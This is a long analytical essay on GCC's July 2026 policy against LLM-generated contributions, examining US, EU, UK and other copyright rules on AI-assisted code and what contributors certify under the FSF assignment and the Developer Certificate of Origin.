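The GNU Project's position was apparently still open to change as of July, since GCC's policy allows for an update to that position. According to lechynte.srht.site, Guix, GNU's package manager, had considered a draft policy of its own. It probably would not have needed one if a rule for all GNU packages had been in force.

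### The July announcement

David Edelsohn announced the policy on GCC's mailing list on 29 July. GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026) lists fourteen messages in the thread by the end of the month, from eight people. Biener wrote four of them, Wakely three, James two and Joseph Myers one. The messages may well contain reasons for the rule, but the index gives only names and subject lines, so attributing any reasons to these developers would be a guess.

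According to unclestephen's Russian report on the announcement, the steering committee said it would revisit the policy as the tools develop and the legal status of generated code becomes clearer. If that is accurate, it is the closest the committee is known to have come to giving a legal reason. The policy page is vaguer and does not mention the law.

Journalists and bloggers offered different explanations for the policy. unclestephen inferred from its wording that GCC mainly worried about where code comes from and whether it could lawfully distribute it. The post on lechynte.srht.site called copyright "the real driver". A French news report, *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code*, grouped GCC with projects such as the Godot game engine and named poor code quality as the recurring reason for such bans. heise's *AI Slop or better code* had already discussed the working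 group's April launch in the context of complaints about low-quality AI submissions.

Concern about copyright explains the rule better than concern about quality does. The rule's length threshold comes from a guide to copyright paperwork, and a project that mainly feared bugs would have little reason to be more lenient with short patches, since one wrong line can break a compiler. The final policy also kept the "Assisted-by" tag and the human sign-off from Wakely's April draft, while relaxing the ban for small changes and tests, so his reasons probably had some influence. But eight people worked on the policy and the steering committee adopted it, and we can't assume they all shared the reasons in Wakely's April emails.

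### The GPLv3 argument in five steps

The claim that GCC declines LLM-generated code in order to protect GPLv3 needs several premises, and they come from different people.

1. Code that an LLM generates has no human author, so nobody holds copyright in it. Wakely stated the conclusion in April, when he called such code "not copyrightable". Albert disputed it for code that a person controls closely enough.
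2. GPLv3's conditions bind only people who need a copyright owner's permission. This premise comes from the licence and from FSFE. Neither Wakely nor Albert mentioned it.
3. Anyone may therefore copy the generated lines out of GCC and put them in a closed compiler. This follows from the first two steps, and it wasn't part of the April exchange either.
4. If GCC accepts such code, its copyright owners will find it harder to enforce GPLv3 on the compiler as a whole. A commentator supplied this premise: lechynte.srht.site argues that a contribution without a human author "undermines the entire enforcement chain".
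5. GCC should therefore decline legally significant LLM output. The steering committee adopted this as its rule, but the policy page doesn't derive it from the other four steps. The blog post made that connection three days after the announcement.

Wakely argued more directly from the first step to the last. He said uncopyrightable code fails GCC's requirements for contributions, so GCC can't take it, however a court would treat GPLv3. Someone could therefore reject the fourth step and still agree with him. His worry about copying doesn't depend on the first four steps, because copied code does have an owner.

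The fourth step, which would make a few unprotected lines a threat to the whole compiler, has the least support. The blog post cites no case in which generated code weakened a GPL claim. FSFE, which accepts the second and third steps, points out that copyright can protect a work as a whole even when it doesn't protect some of the parts.

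## Deciding whether AI-assisted code has a human author

Under current US guidance, Wakely is right that nobody owns code that comes from a short prompt, and Albert is right that people can own some of the code they rework themselves. A lot of programming falls between these cases, and the law there is unsettled.

### The Copyright Office's report

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (29 January 2025), by the U.S. Copyright Office, gives the most detailed official answer in the United States. It is guidance, so judges don't have to follow it, and the Office expects courts to refine the human authorship requirement, partly by reviewing the Office's refusals to register works. A programmer whose application is refused may still own the copyright in the code, but will have to persuade a judge.

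The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces, at least with the technology generally available at the time. A prompt conveys the user's idea, and the system determines how to express it. Courts already treated people who commission work from other people similarly. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), which the Office cites, a customer claimed to be an author of software it had commissioned. The appeals court rejected the claim, comparing someone who supplies the idea for a program to someone who supplies the disk.

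A person who gives detailed instructions can be the author if the other party only carries them out. In *Andrien*, a case about a collection of maps, the customer had directed a printer so closely that only "simple transcription" remained, and the court held that the customer was the author. The Copyright Office accepts that AI systems might one day work like that printer, but found no evidence that they did in 2025.

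To illustrate the gap, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture showed the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. The system also determined the cat's breed, pose and expression. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

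Users often revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. The U.S. Copyright Office compares this to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. The effort is irrelevant because US copyright protects originality, not hard work. Choosing the best output isn't authorship either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Office the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Having the idea doesn't make the shopper the author of a picture someone else made.

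Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagreed, arguing that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. This argument is stronger for code than for pictures, because a text prompt can't specify every part of a picture, but a programmer can write a prompt that is already close to code. The dice comparison also fits badly when a programmer tells the model to move one check above another and leave the rest of the function alone.

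LLMs have become much better at following instructions since January 2025, but that doesn't necessarily make their users authors. The Copyright Office considers how much control a person has, and even with a perfectly predictable system, the user could make none of the expressive choices. Modern coding agents can turn one sentence into a finished function, test it and rewrite whatever fails, so the user makes fewer of those choices. The Office anticipated that better control might change its conclusion and that more automation might strengthen it.

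### Three ways to own part of the result

A person can own the parts of an AI output in which their earlier work is still perceptible. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face surrounded by roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the human drawing still "clearly perceptible" in it. The registration didn't cover the realistic lips, lighting and shadows. Another applicant had software repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, partly because it didn't clearly show the original photograph.

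Creative selection or arrangement also counts as human authorship. The Office registered a comic book that combined human-written text with AI-generated images. The registration covered the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the text and images, but not the images themselves. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough.

Someone who modifies AI output creatively owns the copyright in the modifications, but anyone may still copy the underlying output. The Supreme Court requires only slight creativity, though how much editing is enough depends on the case.

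None of this is necessary when a person uses AI only to brainstorm or outline, and then writes the work without incorporating the output. The Copyright Office says this shouldn't affect the copyright. For example, a developer might ask an LLM how other compilers handle overflow, then write the code without copying from the answer.

### What the courts have added

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by the Creativity Machine, a system he had built. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because a human being must author a work "in the first instance".

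Thaler had also argued that he directed the machine, which might have made him the author. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman reports in *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* that the trial court held he had waived this argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office. The appeals court therefore did not say how much human input is enough, according to LexBlog.

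The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. It gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). The appeals court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court hasn't endorsed it. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the justices can still take up human authorship in a later case.

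A commentator in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the human authorship requirement to have little practical effect. That is probably right where a machine would be named as the sole author, since people who want a copyright will name themselves instead. But they then have to show what they contributed, which is the issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

In 2022 Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, entering as many as 600 prompts, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Théâtre D’opéra Spatial”*. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He claimed copyright in all of it, and the US Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the part that Midjourney had generated.

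Allen sued in September 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office answered in January 2026 in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. It had told Allen that his edits added "new creative authorship", and it argues that he could probably have registered the picture by limiting his claim to what he did himself. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

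Allen's case matters more to GCC than Thaler's because a programmer who wrote 600 prompts for a GCC patch would be in much the same position as Allen. Even so, the case may not settle much. The court has to decide whether the Office's refusal was "arbitrary" or unlawful. According to the Office, judges defer to an agency on the facts but interpret the statute themselves. If Allen loses, the court may have decided only that the Office judged this particular picture reasonably. A ruling that his prompts made him the author would be a bigger change, but other courts wouldn't have to follow a single trial court in Colorado.

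The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Allen was still waiting for one on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no later ruling has turned up.

### Why code is harder than pictures

The Office's main examples are pictures, and copyright covers less of a program than of a picture. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York set out a test that many US courts have since used. A judge examines the program at several levels of detail, from its overall purpose down to individual lines, and filters out whatever copyright can't protect. The judge then compares only what remains with the alleged copy.

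The filter removes ideas, methods, and anything already in the public domain. It also removes choices that efficiency dictates, since there may be only one or two sensible ways to make a piece of code fast. It removes lines needed for compatibility as well, because the programmer had no real choice about them if the function has to work with a certain processor or call another program in a fixed way.

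Copyright therefore protects a line of AI-assisted code only if a person supplied its expression and there was a creative choice to make. Even a programmer who types a line by hand has no copyright in it if the line left no room for such a choice. When an LLM supplies the expression, the line can involve a creative choice that nobody owns.

Consider an 80-line GCC function that finds places where a program reads the same memory location twice and removes the second read. GCC's existing code determines how the function receives its input and which other functions it calls. The processor and the known method for removing such reads determine more of the code. Suppose a court filtered out 45 lines for these reasons and kept 35, including 10 lines of comments. A real court wouldn't count lines this exactly, but some split of this kind is realistic.

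The comments are probably the safest part of a copyright claim to the remaining 35 lines, because they don't affect how the program runs and the programmer can word the same explanation in many ways.

### One function made five ways

If the programmer types all 80 lines by hand, the 35 lines almost certainly have a human author and copyright protection. The main doubt is whether a court would filter out the same lines, a question that arises for all software, with or without AI.

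Autocompletion is less clear. Suppose the programmer plans the function and types most of it, while the editor suggests the ends of lines and occasionally a whole block. Accepting a variable name or closing bracket doesn't affect authorship. But if the programmer accepts a 12-line loop with one keystroke, the LLM wrote that loop, and accepting it is the kind of choice the Office says isn't authorship. The programmer probably owns the lines they typed and the arrangement of the whole function, but not the loop. Authorship of the function as a whole is fairly certain, but authorship of any given line is much less so, especially since most people keep no record of which lines they typed.

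If the programmer gives the LLM only a one-line prompt, such as "remove repeated memory reads in this pass", probably no one owns any of the 80 lines it writes, because the programmer supplied only an idea. Running the tests and approving the result would not change this, nor would prompting the LLM twenty times and keeping the fastest version. The Copyright Office's position is firm and *Thaler* supports it, so this conclusion is about as certain as any in current US law on AI, although *Allen* could still change the answer on repeated prompts.

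In the hardest case, a programmer writes detailed pseudocode, an outline of a program in a mixture of code and ordinary language, and asks an LLM to turn it into C++. Suppose the pseudocode is 50 lines long and already contains the names, comments, division into steps and order of the checks. Copyright can protect the pseudocode as a written work. If its expression is still perceptible in the C++, the programmer should own that part, just as Kashtanova owned the drawing.

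This has two problems. Pseudocode exists mainly to describe a method, which copyright doesn't cover, so a court might filter out much of what carried over. Some creative choices may also have come from the LLM, such as a way to store earlier reads that the pseudocode never mentioned. A line-by-line translation looks more like the printer's work in *Andrien*, while a list of requirements such as "handle volatile memory correctly" is just a long prompt. The comments and distinctive structure that survive from real pseudocode are probably protected. The programmer should keep the pseudocode, because without it nobody can compare it with the code.

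In the last version, an LLM generates the function, and the programmer splits it into three smaller functions, rewrites 30 lines and replaces the comments. Copyright probably protects the new comments, the creative parts of the rewritten lines and perhaps the new structure. It doesn't protect the unchanged lines. Changes that only fix a bug or make the code faster may not be protected either, since function or efficiency may have dictated them. Renaming a few variables would be a weak basis for a copyright claim.

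A substantial rewrite of AI-generated code probably gives the programmer some copyright, but the scope of that copyright is quite uncertain. In the worst case, a competitor that obtained the generated version could use it instead.

### GCC's stricter line

GCC would accept the handwritten function. It would decline the versions that began with a one-line prompt, pseudocode, or generated code that the programmer restructured. Its decision on the autocompleted version depends on how it counts accepted suggestions, and the 12-line loop alone would fall below its threshold.

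The Copyright Office judges AI-assisted code by what the person contributed, while GCC judges it by the LLM's contribution. A contributor can therefore own the copyright in 50 rewritten lines that GCC won't accept. GCC may also accept a 10-line generated fix in which nobody owns a copyright.

GCC's simple rule spares volunteer maintainers the case-by-case analysis that the U.S. Copyright Office calls for. Allen's application shows that this analysis can involve far more work than a maintainer could do for an 80-line patch. Allen applied in September 2022, and the Office asked for the image Midjourney had originally generated. It refused registration that December and had rejected two requests to reconsider by September 2023, according to the McBrayer timeline. Allen sued a year later.

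Reading the patch doesn't help much, since two identical functions can differ in legal status if one programmer typed the code and the other prompted an AI for it. Even if the contributor kept perfect records, other developers will later edit the function and mix copyrighted lines with uncopyrighted ones. GCC can start accepting such code if the law becomes clearer, but removing it from the compiler after years of changes would be much harder.

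The rule can be criticized for refusing code that has a clear human author. A careful programmer who writes 50 lines of pseudocode for an LLM may contribute more creative expression than one who types a routine function by hand, yet GCC accepts only the second programmer's code. The rule also saves maintainers less work than it seems to, because they still have to decide when a rewritten function derives from LLM output.

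As a compromise, GCC could ask contributors to submit their pseudocode, or the LLM's original output, along with the finished patch. A reviewer could then see roughly what the person added without investigating. The Copyright Office already does something similar when it registers mixed works with a short statement excluding the AI-generated part. But contributors could write the pseudocode after the patch, and a reviewer would still have to judge whether the human part was creative or just functional.

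GCC's rule makes sense as a way to avoid those judgments, especially for a project that depends on a few reviewers, but it is a poor guide to who owns AI-assisted code. A project with time to review such records could reasonably accept the pseudocode version, and perhaps the restructured one, without contradicting the Copyright Office.

### The European Union

The EU has no separate copyright rule for AI output. Its Software Directive protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", but doesn't protect the ideas behind the program, including those behind its interfaces. The EU's top court applied this in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), holding that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality or its programming language. European courts would therefore also deny protection to part of the 80-line function, though by different steps than an American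 court.

The best evidence on AI is a 2024 survey of EU governments, which the U.S. Copyright Office summarises. The governments agreed that only a natural person can be an author and that AI-generated content may qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant". Most saw no need for new protection. The same year, a Czech court held that an AI tool can't be the author of a work.

In the EU, the handwritten function would therefore have an owner, and the one from a one-line prompt almost certainly wouldn't. Whether the other three would have owners depends on what "significant" means. A survey of governments isn't law, and a court in Germany or France could give detailed prompts more or less weight than the Copyright Office does.

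### The United Kingdom

In the UK, even a function generated from a one-line prompt might have a copyright owner. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 deals with works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and protection lasts fifty years from when the work was made. The section can cover code because programs count as literary works in the UK.

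Parliament passed this law long before LLMs existed, and it is unclear who makes the arrangements when a programmer uses a commercial model. The programmer is the natural candidate because they wrote the prompt, but the company that trained and runs the model also arranged a great deal. A court might decide differently for a one-line prompt than for a week of detailed instructions.

UK law also requires literary works to be original, and courts normally find originality in the author's choices. Section 9(3) applies only when there is no human author to make those choices. A judge could read the section as an exception to the usual idea of originality, or could decide that most generated code fails the requirement and gets no protection.

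When the UK's Intellectual Property Office consulted on section 9(3) in 2021, it found no court decisions applying it to AI, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. It left the law unchanged because it couldn't tell whether removing the protection would help or harm innovation. In December 2024 the government opened another consultation, which again asked about computer-generated works. Repeal would bring the UK much closer to the US and the EU, so a project planning for decades shouldn't depend on the section.

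### One program under many laws

GCC has users all over the world, and copyright law differs by country. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a country's courts generally apply their own law when asked to protect a foreign work. The same 80 lines of code can therefore have a copyright owner in one country but not in another.

Countries outside the UK also differ on authorship. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because the user had chosen more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments. The decision is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Copyright Office's view of repeated prompting, although it doesn't bind other courts. Japan's guidelines list the number of attempts among the relevant factors. South Korea protects only the parts of an output that a person has changed, which is close to the American position. Hong Kong, India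 and New Zealand have provisions similar to section 9(3), and it is equally unclear how they apply to AI.

Suppose a company sells a closed-source compiler containing the function that was generated from the one-line prompt, which it copied from GCC. In the United States, probably nobody could object to copying those lines. In the UK, the contributor might own them and have licensed them only under GPLv3, so selling the same compiler there could infringe the contributor's copyright. If the company wanted to ship one version everywhere, it would have to take that risk seriously.

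Foreign ownership could also restrict GCC itself, so the project can't assume that generated code is free to use everywhere just because nobody owns it in the United States. If a British court decided that the AI company had made the necessary arrangements, GCC would need that company's permission to distribute the function in the UK, unless the company had already passed its rights to the user.

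A cautious project would therefore assume that generated code has no owner when the project relies on copyleft, but that someone might own it when the project checks whether it may distribute that code. Applying both assumptions to every patch in every country would be unworkable. GCC's length limit and its ban on derived code at least apply the same way to contributors in London, Beijing or Denver, because neither depends on who owns the output.

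## What contributors certify about ownership

GCC contributors either sign the FSF's copyright assignment, promising that they own the copyright, or certify the DCO, promising only that they have the right to submit the code. Wakely said that generated code doesn't meet GCC's legal prerequisites, but whether he is right depends partly on which document the contributor uses.

### The assignment contract

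The Free Software Foundation's *Assignment* (2020) is a copy of the contract for GNU Emacs. *Transfer of Copyright* is a template of the same contract with a blank for the program's name, so the wording isn't specific to Emacs.

In section 1, the contributor transfers the copyright in their changes to the program, including its documentation, to the FSF. The transfer covers past and future changes, so the contributor signs only once. The FSF gets all the rights of a copyright owner, including the right to enforce the copyright. In return, it lets contributors use their own changes as they see fit, though this permission doesn't cover the rest of the program.

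Under section 2, contributors must occasionally report their changes, along with any rights they know of that other people hold and that might conflict with the transfer. In sections 4 and 5, the FSF promises to distribute the changes only on terms that let everyone redistribute them, and to offer any program based on them as source code. Section 6 gives the FSF and the public a free licence to any patent or other copyright that a contributor could use to undermine the transfer. The remaining sections, apart from section 7, cover further paperwork and the governing law of the United States and Massachusetts.

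Section 7 matters most for LLM-generated code. In it, the contributor warrants (promises as a fact) that they are "the sole copyright holder" of everything they convey, now or in the future. If somebody else owns the code and the FSF loses money as a result, the contributor must cover the loss, including court-awarded damages and legal costs. They don't have to defend the FSF against a baseless claim, but they must cooperate in the defence.

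Because the warranty has no exception for honest mistakes, a contributor who unknowingly submits somebody else's code owes the Free Software Foundation as much as one who copied it on purpose. An older version of the form also made contributors pay for claims based on an "alleged breach".

GCC's C++ library came with a letter from the Free Software Foundation explaining the form. The letter's writer assumes that the contributor wrote the changes personally, and warns that anyone else who wrote parts may have to sign papers too, which an LLM can't do.

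### Why the FSF wanted one owner

In *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia University, says that registering a copyright brings large procedural advantages in the United States, and that the FSF needs good records of who wrote what in order to register. He also says that only the copyright holder can enforce the GPL, and that enforcing it for a program with several authors requires all of them to cooperate. If the FSF is the only owner, it doesn't have to find and persuade them. A note from January 2025 says that users may have other legal ways to get source code, but that the copyright holder is still best placed to enforce the licence.

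Even so, GNU used to accept code that nobody owned. The GNU Project's *Legal Issues about Contributing Code to GNU*, last updated in 2009, lists putting code in the public domain as one of three ways to contribute. The GNU Project could still use such code, though it acknowledged that people could then keep modified versions closed. It was relaxed about this for small contributions, since putting only those in the public domain "doesn't leave much of a loophole for hoarders".

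Until June 2021, GCC also let contributors who didn't want to assign copyright sign a disclaimer putting their changes in the public domain. Merrill (2021), in *gcc-wwwdocs branch master updated*, deleted the paragraph about this option from GCC's website.

This is a problem for Wakely's argument. If GCC accepted public-domain patches for years, a lack of copyright can't by itself have made a patch legally unacceptable. However, a disclaimer came from an identifiable person who had written the code and knew whether they had copied it. When GNU developers found packages "floating around" as public domain, the GNU Project might still want to trace the authors and get their confirmation, which is impossible for LLM output because it has no author. GCC could also accept an occasional public-domain patch more easily than a steady supply of generated code.

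### What changed in June 2021

On 1 June 2021, the steering committee stopped requiring contributors to assign their copyright. Edelsohn announced that people who had already assigned it didn't need to do anything. Others could add a sign-off to each patch, and developers with commit access could certify all their future commits at once by adding their names to a list.

Merrill updated GCC's mission statement to match. The old version had required the FSF to hold the copyrights in the compilers, and the new one let individual authors hold them too. Patches had previously needed to be legally acceptable "for inclusion into the GNU project", but now the test was whether GCC could legally redistribute them under the applicable licence. Code copied without permission fails this test, but code that nobody owns seems to pass it, because nobody can object to its redistribution.

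The same edit removed the public-domain option. Merrill's commit message mentions only the DCO, so it's unclear whether the GCC project had come to see unowned code as a problem or just thought the old disclaimer was no longer needed.

Moglen (2021), in *GCC Drops Requirement of Copyright Assignment to FSF*, gave an independent legal opinion the next day. Nothing changed for GCC's users, who still received it under GPLv3. He expected the FSF to remain the main copyright holder for a long time, but thought GCC would have to start taking other owners into account. In the discussion after Edelsohn's announcement, Giacomo Tesio worried that one of those owners might become a "copyright troll" years later and harm users. Merrill thought the risk was much lower for GCC than for Linux.

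The FSF still prefers an assignment for large contributions, according to GCC.

### What the DCO covers

GCC's *Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) Sign-off* reproduces version 1.1 of the certificate, which has four clauses. A contributor relies on one of the first three and always accepts the last:

- (a) They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file.
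- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open source licence, and that licence gives them the right to submit it with modifications.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave them the contribution directly, and they haven't modified it.
- (d) The contribution and the sign-off are public, and the project may keep a record of them indefinitely.

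The certificate doesn't mention owning the code or holding its copyright. Under the kernel's rules, signers certify that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on. Laurent Pinchart (2025) quoted these rules in *What about trust?* to correct a commenter on an LWN article who had written that a sign-off implies authorship. An employee can therefore sign for code that their employer owns, if the employer has agreed.

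The DCO also has no equivalent of section 7 of the assignment, so the signer doesn't promise to pay for anyone's losses. GCC mainly gets a public statement from somebody it can contact if a problem comes up. The signer can use an established online name, but someone who wants to stay anonymous to the public has to go through the FSF assignment process.

Some developers would like contributors to promise more. In July 2026, people working on GHC, a Haskell compiler, discussed AI-generated code. One wrote that all that mattered was affirming "I own the code, intellectually and legally". Another replied that contributors apparently can't say this about unmodified LLM output in the United States. The reply is right about ownership, but the DCO doesn't require that claim. Andreas (2026), writing from a maintainer's perspective, didn't think it would hurt GHC if parts of it entered the public domain.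 GHC has a permissive licence, so it would lose less than GCC would.

### A patch the contributor wrote

Suppose the chip company's programmer types the forty-line patch by hand. They know where the code came from, but the company owns it, so they would break the warranty of sole ownership if they signed the assignment by themselves. This is common. The Software Freedom Conservancy says that almost no contributors to larger free software projects hold their own copyrights, and that their employers most likely do.

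When a company has a claim to a programmer's code, it usually signs a disclaimer giving up that claim. The programmer's warranty is then true, and the FSF receives the copyright. Under the DCO, clause (a) is true if the company has agreed to the submission. The company keeps its copyright, and GCC receives the code under GPLv3.

### A patch nobody owns

Now suppose an LLM writes the forty lines from a one-line prompt without reproducing anyone's code. The assignment transfers nothing, because it covers only the contributor's copyright and the lines have none. The FSF can distribute the lines, as anybody can, but it has no copyright in them to register or enforce.

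Read literally, the warranty is false, since the contributor can't be the sole copyright holder of something that has no copyright. They probably wouldn't have to pay anything, because section 7 makes them pay only when another owner's rights harm the FSF. If the contributor had rewritten half of the patch, the warranty would arguably be true, since nobody else would hold any copyright in it. They would know that they had used an LLM, but not exactly how much of the result they owned.

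The DCO is harder to apply. Clause (a) requires the signer to have created at least part of the contribution, and someone who gave a model a one-sentence prompt has a weak claim to have created the forty lines of C++ it produced. But the certificate doesn't define "created", and a programmer who planned the change and edited the output could fairly say they created part of it.

Clause (b) looks more promising, because the patch modifies GCC, and GPLv3 lets anyone do that. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* says that most people point the LLM at an existing codebase rather than starting with only a prompt, and that if the codebase is copyleft, their changes must carry its licence. But clause (b) refers to modifications that the signer created "in whole or in part", so it raises the same difficulty as clause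 (a). Clause (c) doesn't help, because an LLM isn't a person who can certify anything.

In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, LWN reader cyphar (2025) thought that no reasonable reading of the DCO would cover LLM-produced code. That is fair for unedited output from a short prompt, but too strict for code that a person has substantially reworked.

It is also unclear whether a programmer has the right to submit unowned code "under the open source license indicated in the file". They have that right in the ordinary sense, because nobody can stop them from submitting it. But FSFE holds that nobody can apply licence terms to uncopyrightable software, which would make this part of the statement false when read strictly.

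Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* points out that source files already mix protected and unprotected material, because so much code is purely functional, and that an open source licence applies only to the protected parts. Developers have always signed off on files like this, and no one thinks those sign-offs are false. On this reading, the programmer can truthfully sign for the forty lines, and GCC gets working code that it is free to distribute but can't protect with GPLv3.

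GCC's policy fits this reading better than it fits Wakely's. As an exception, maintainers may accept a 200-line generated test, which is long enough to need a certificate or an assignment. If no human could truthfully sign for LLM output, contributors who use the DCO could hardly use that exception.

### A patch somebody else owns

In the worst case, the LLM reproduces forty lines from another company's program, whose licence doesn't allow this use. The promises in both documents are then false, but the programmer doesn't know this and can't find out by reading the patch.

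If the programmer signed the assignment, the FSF doesn't receive the other company's copyright, because the programmer didn't own it, but it does receive the programmer's promise to cover its losses. If the other company sues the FSF and wins, and the damages and legal costs come to $200,000, the programmer owes the FSF that amount despite having acted in good faith. An individual may not be able to pay it, and GCC would still have to remove or replace the code.

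A programmer who used the DCO has also made a false statement. In clause (a), they state as fact that they have the right to submit the code. The words "to the best of my knowledge" appear only in clause (b), where they apply to the licence of the earlier work. GCC gets the signer's name, but no permission to use the code and no promise of compensation.

The sign-off doesn't protect GCC from a claim by the copyright owner either. According to FSFE, infringement in most jurisdictions doesn't depend on intent, so not knowing that an LLM copied something is no defence. Liability generally falls on whoever distributes the copy.

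If the copied code has a free licence compatible with GPLv3, GCC can keep the code as long as it follows the licence's terms. These often require preserving the author's copyright notice, which the programmer can't do without knowing that there was an author.

### Whether a person can sign for LLM output

Wakely and Albert agreed that an LLM can't certify the DCO. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has the same rule, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify it. That is a better reason than the one in Wakely's April email, that LLM output is not copyrightable. The DCO doesn't require copyright, and an LLM couldn't certify it even if somebody owned every line of its output.

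They disagreed about whether a human can sign for the LLM's work. The kernel's policy is closer to Albert's view. A person may submit AI-generated code if they review all of it, ensure that it complies with the kernel's licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

Red Hat also thinks contributors can sign the DCO for AI-assisted code. It says the DCO has never required every line to be a person's own creative expression. In its view, the DCO is about responsibility, which means that contributors believe they have the right to submit the code and that maintainers can reasonably expect them to have done some checking first. Red Hat compares the worry about LLMs to companies' earlier fear that open source projects might contain "laundered" code with a hidden owner, which it says proved unfounded. It admits it has a commercial interest in AI and says projects are entitled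 to ban AI-assisted contributions.

This argument works well for code that nobody owns, but less well for copied code. Red Hat describes a contributor who "believes" they have the right to submit the code, but under clause (a) the contributor states that they do have it. In practice, everyone signs based on belief, since even a careful programmer can misread an employment contract. But as Wakely pointed out, people have much better grounds for that belief when they typed the code themselves.

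During a Debian debate about AI-assisted contributions, Linux kernel developer Theodore Ts'o questioned whether people and LLMs are so different (*GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). He pointed out that people also combine code they saw years ago without remembering it, and that some paste in code without checking its licence. Yet nobody concludes from this that humans should be banned from contributing. Ts'o didn't mention the DCO, but his argument applies to it.

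He also gave the example of a programmer who replaces a slow sorting method with quicksort, a faster one. There are a limited number of ways to write quicksort in C, and the programmer might unconsciously reproduce a version from a textbook or a closed-source program. Ts'o doubted that this would be a problem and asked what would change if an LLM did it. Tomaselli (2026) replied that the legal situation usually changes a lot, because a human can write quicksort without having seen it, while an LLM needs millions of examples.

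Tomaselli doesn't explain why this difference would matter to a court. The owner of copied code has much the same complaint whether a person or an LLM copied it. But Ts'o's example is an easy case, since copyright protects very little of a short standard algorithm. A human who unconsciously copied longer, more distinctive code could be infringing too.

GNU's old rules for contributors support part of his argument. The GNU Project told people not to look at Unix source code while working on a GNU program, but didn't consider it a serious problem if they had read it in the past, as long as they didn't copy anything in particular from it. So GNU expected programmers to know what they were looking at as they worked, though it never demanded certainty about what they remembered. Someone who accepts LLM output can't know what the model is drawing on.

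That is the main weakness of the case for signing. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes the same problem in the kernel project. Michal Hocko asked how maintainers were supposed to know whether generated code contained copyrighted material, and Sasha Levin answered that this was what the submitter's sign-off was for. Corbet was not reassured, because submitters are probably no better able than maintainers to judge the copyright status of LLM output. Levin had submitted an LLM-generated patch, and the maintainer who accepted it was surprised to learn how he had made it.

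The DCO contains no promise to cover losses, which leaves another gap in Albert's argument that the sign-off puts the legal burden on the signer. His argument fits the FSF assignment better, because that contract makes the contributor pay for losses. It is less clear that many people would volunteer to take responsibility for generated code on those terms.

Some generated patches carry little of this risk. Ts'o describes a series of 61 patches that changed the type of one number throughout the kernel. An LLM generated most of the series, and a senior developer then checked it. Most of the edits followed mechanically from the change of type, so the LLM had little to copy from elsewhere. The developer could sign for them with about as much confidence as if they had used search and replace. They could be much less confident about a new 500-line optimisation pass, where the LLM could copy far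 more.

GCC's arrangements make it easy to give assurances about generated code without thinking about it. Developers who add their names to the DCO list in *MAINTAINERS* certify "all your subsequent contributions" (Merrill, 2021), and the FSF assignment also covers future work. Someone who signed either one in 2021 and started using an LLM in 2025 has given the same assurance about generated patches as about handwritten ones, perhaps without noticing.

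A project that wants to accept generated code could ask contributors for a more modest statement that they can support. For example, they could state which parts an LLM wrote, how they checked those parts, and that they know of no copying. This statement would need to be separate from the certificate, because there is only one official DCO text, according to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*.

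### Employers and AI providers

Using an LLM doesn't remove the need for an employer's agreement. If the chip company's programmer rewrites half of a generated patch, the company probably owns any copyright in that half. GCC recommends the FSF assignment to contributors who need an explicit disclaimer from their employer. The GNU Project wanted a vice president or general manager to sign the disclaimer or, failing that, someone who signs the company's software licences.

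An employer's disclaimer covers only the employer's own claims to the code. The employer has no claim to the part an LLM generated, so it gives up nothing there, and the employer's signature is not evidence of whether the LLM copied somebody else's code.

AI providers' terms often assign the output to the user, but this doesn't prove that the user owns a copyright in it, because an assignment transfers only the rights that the provider has. Neither the provider nor the programmer wrote the generated code, so under current US guidance neither is its author, and a contract between them can't create a copyright. For the same reason, a contributor who assigns that code to the FSF transfers no copyright in it.

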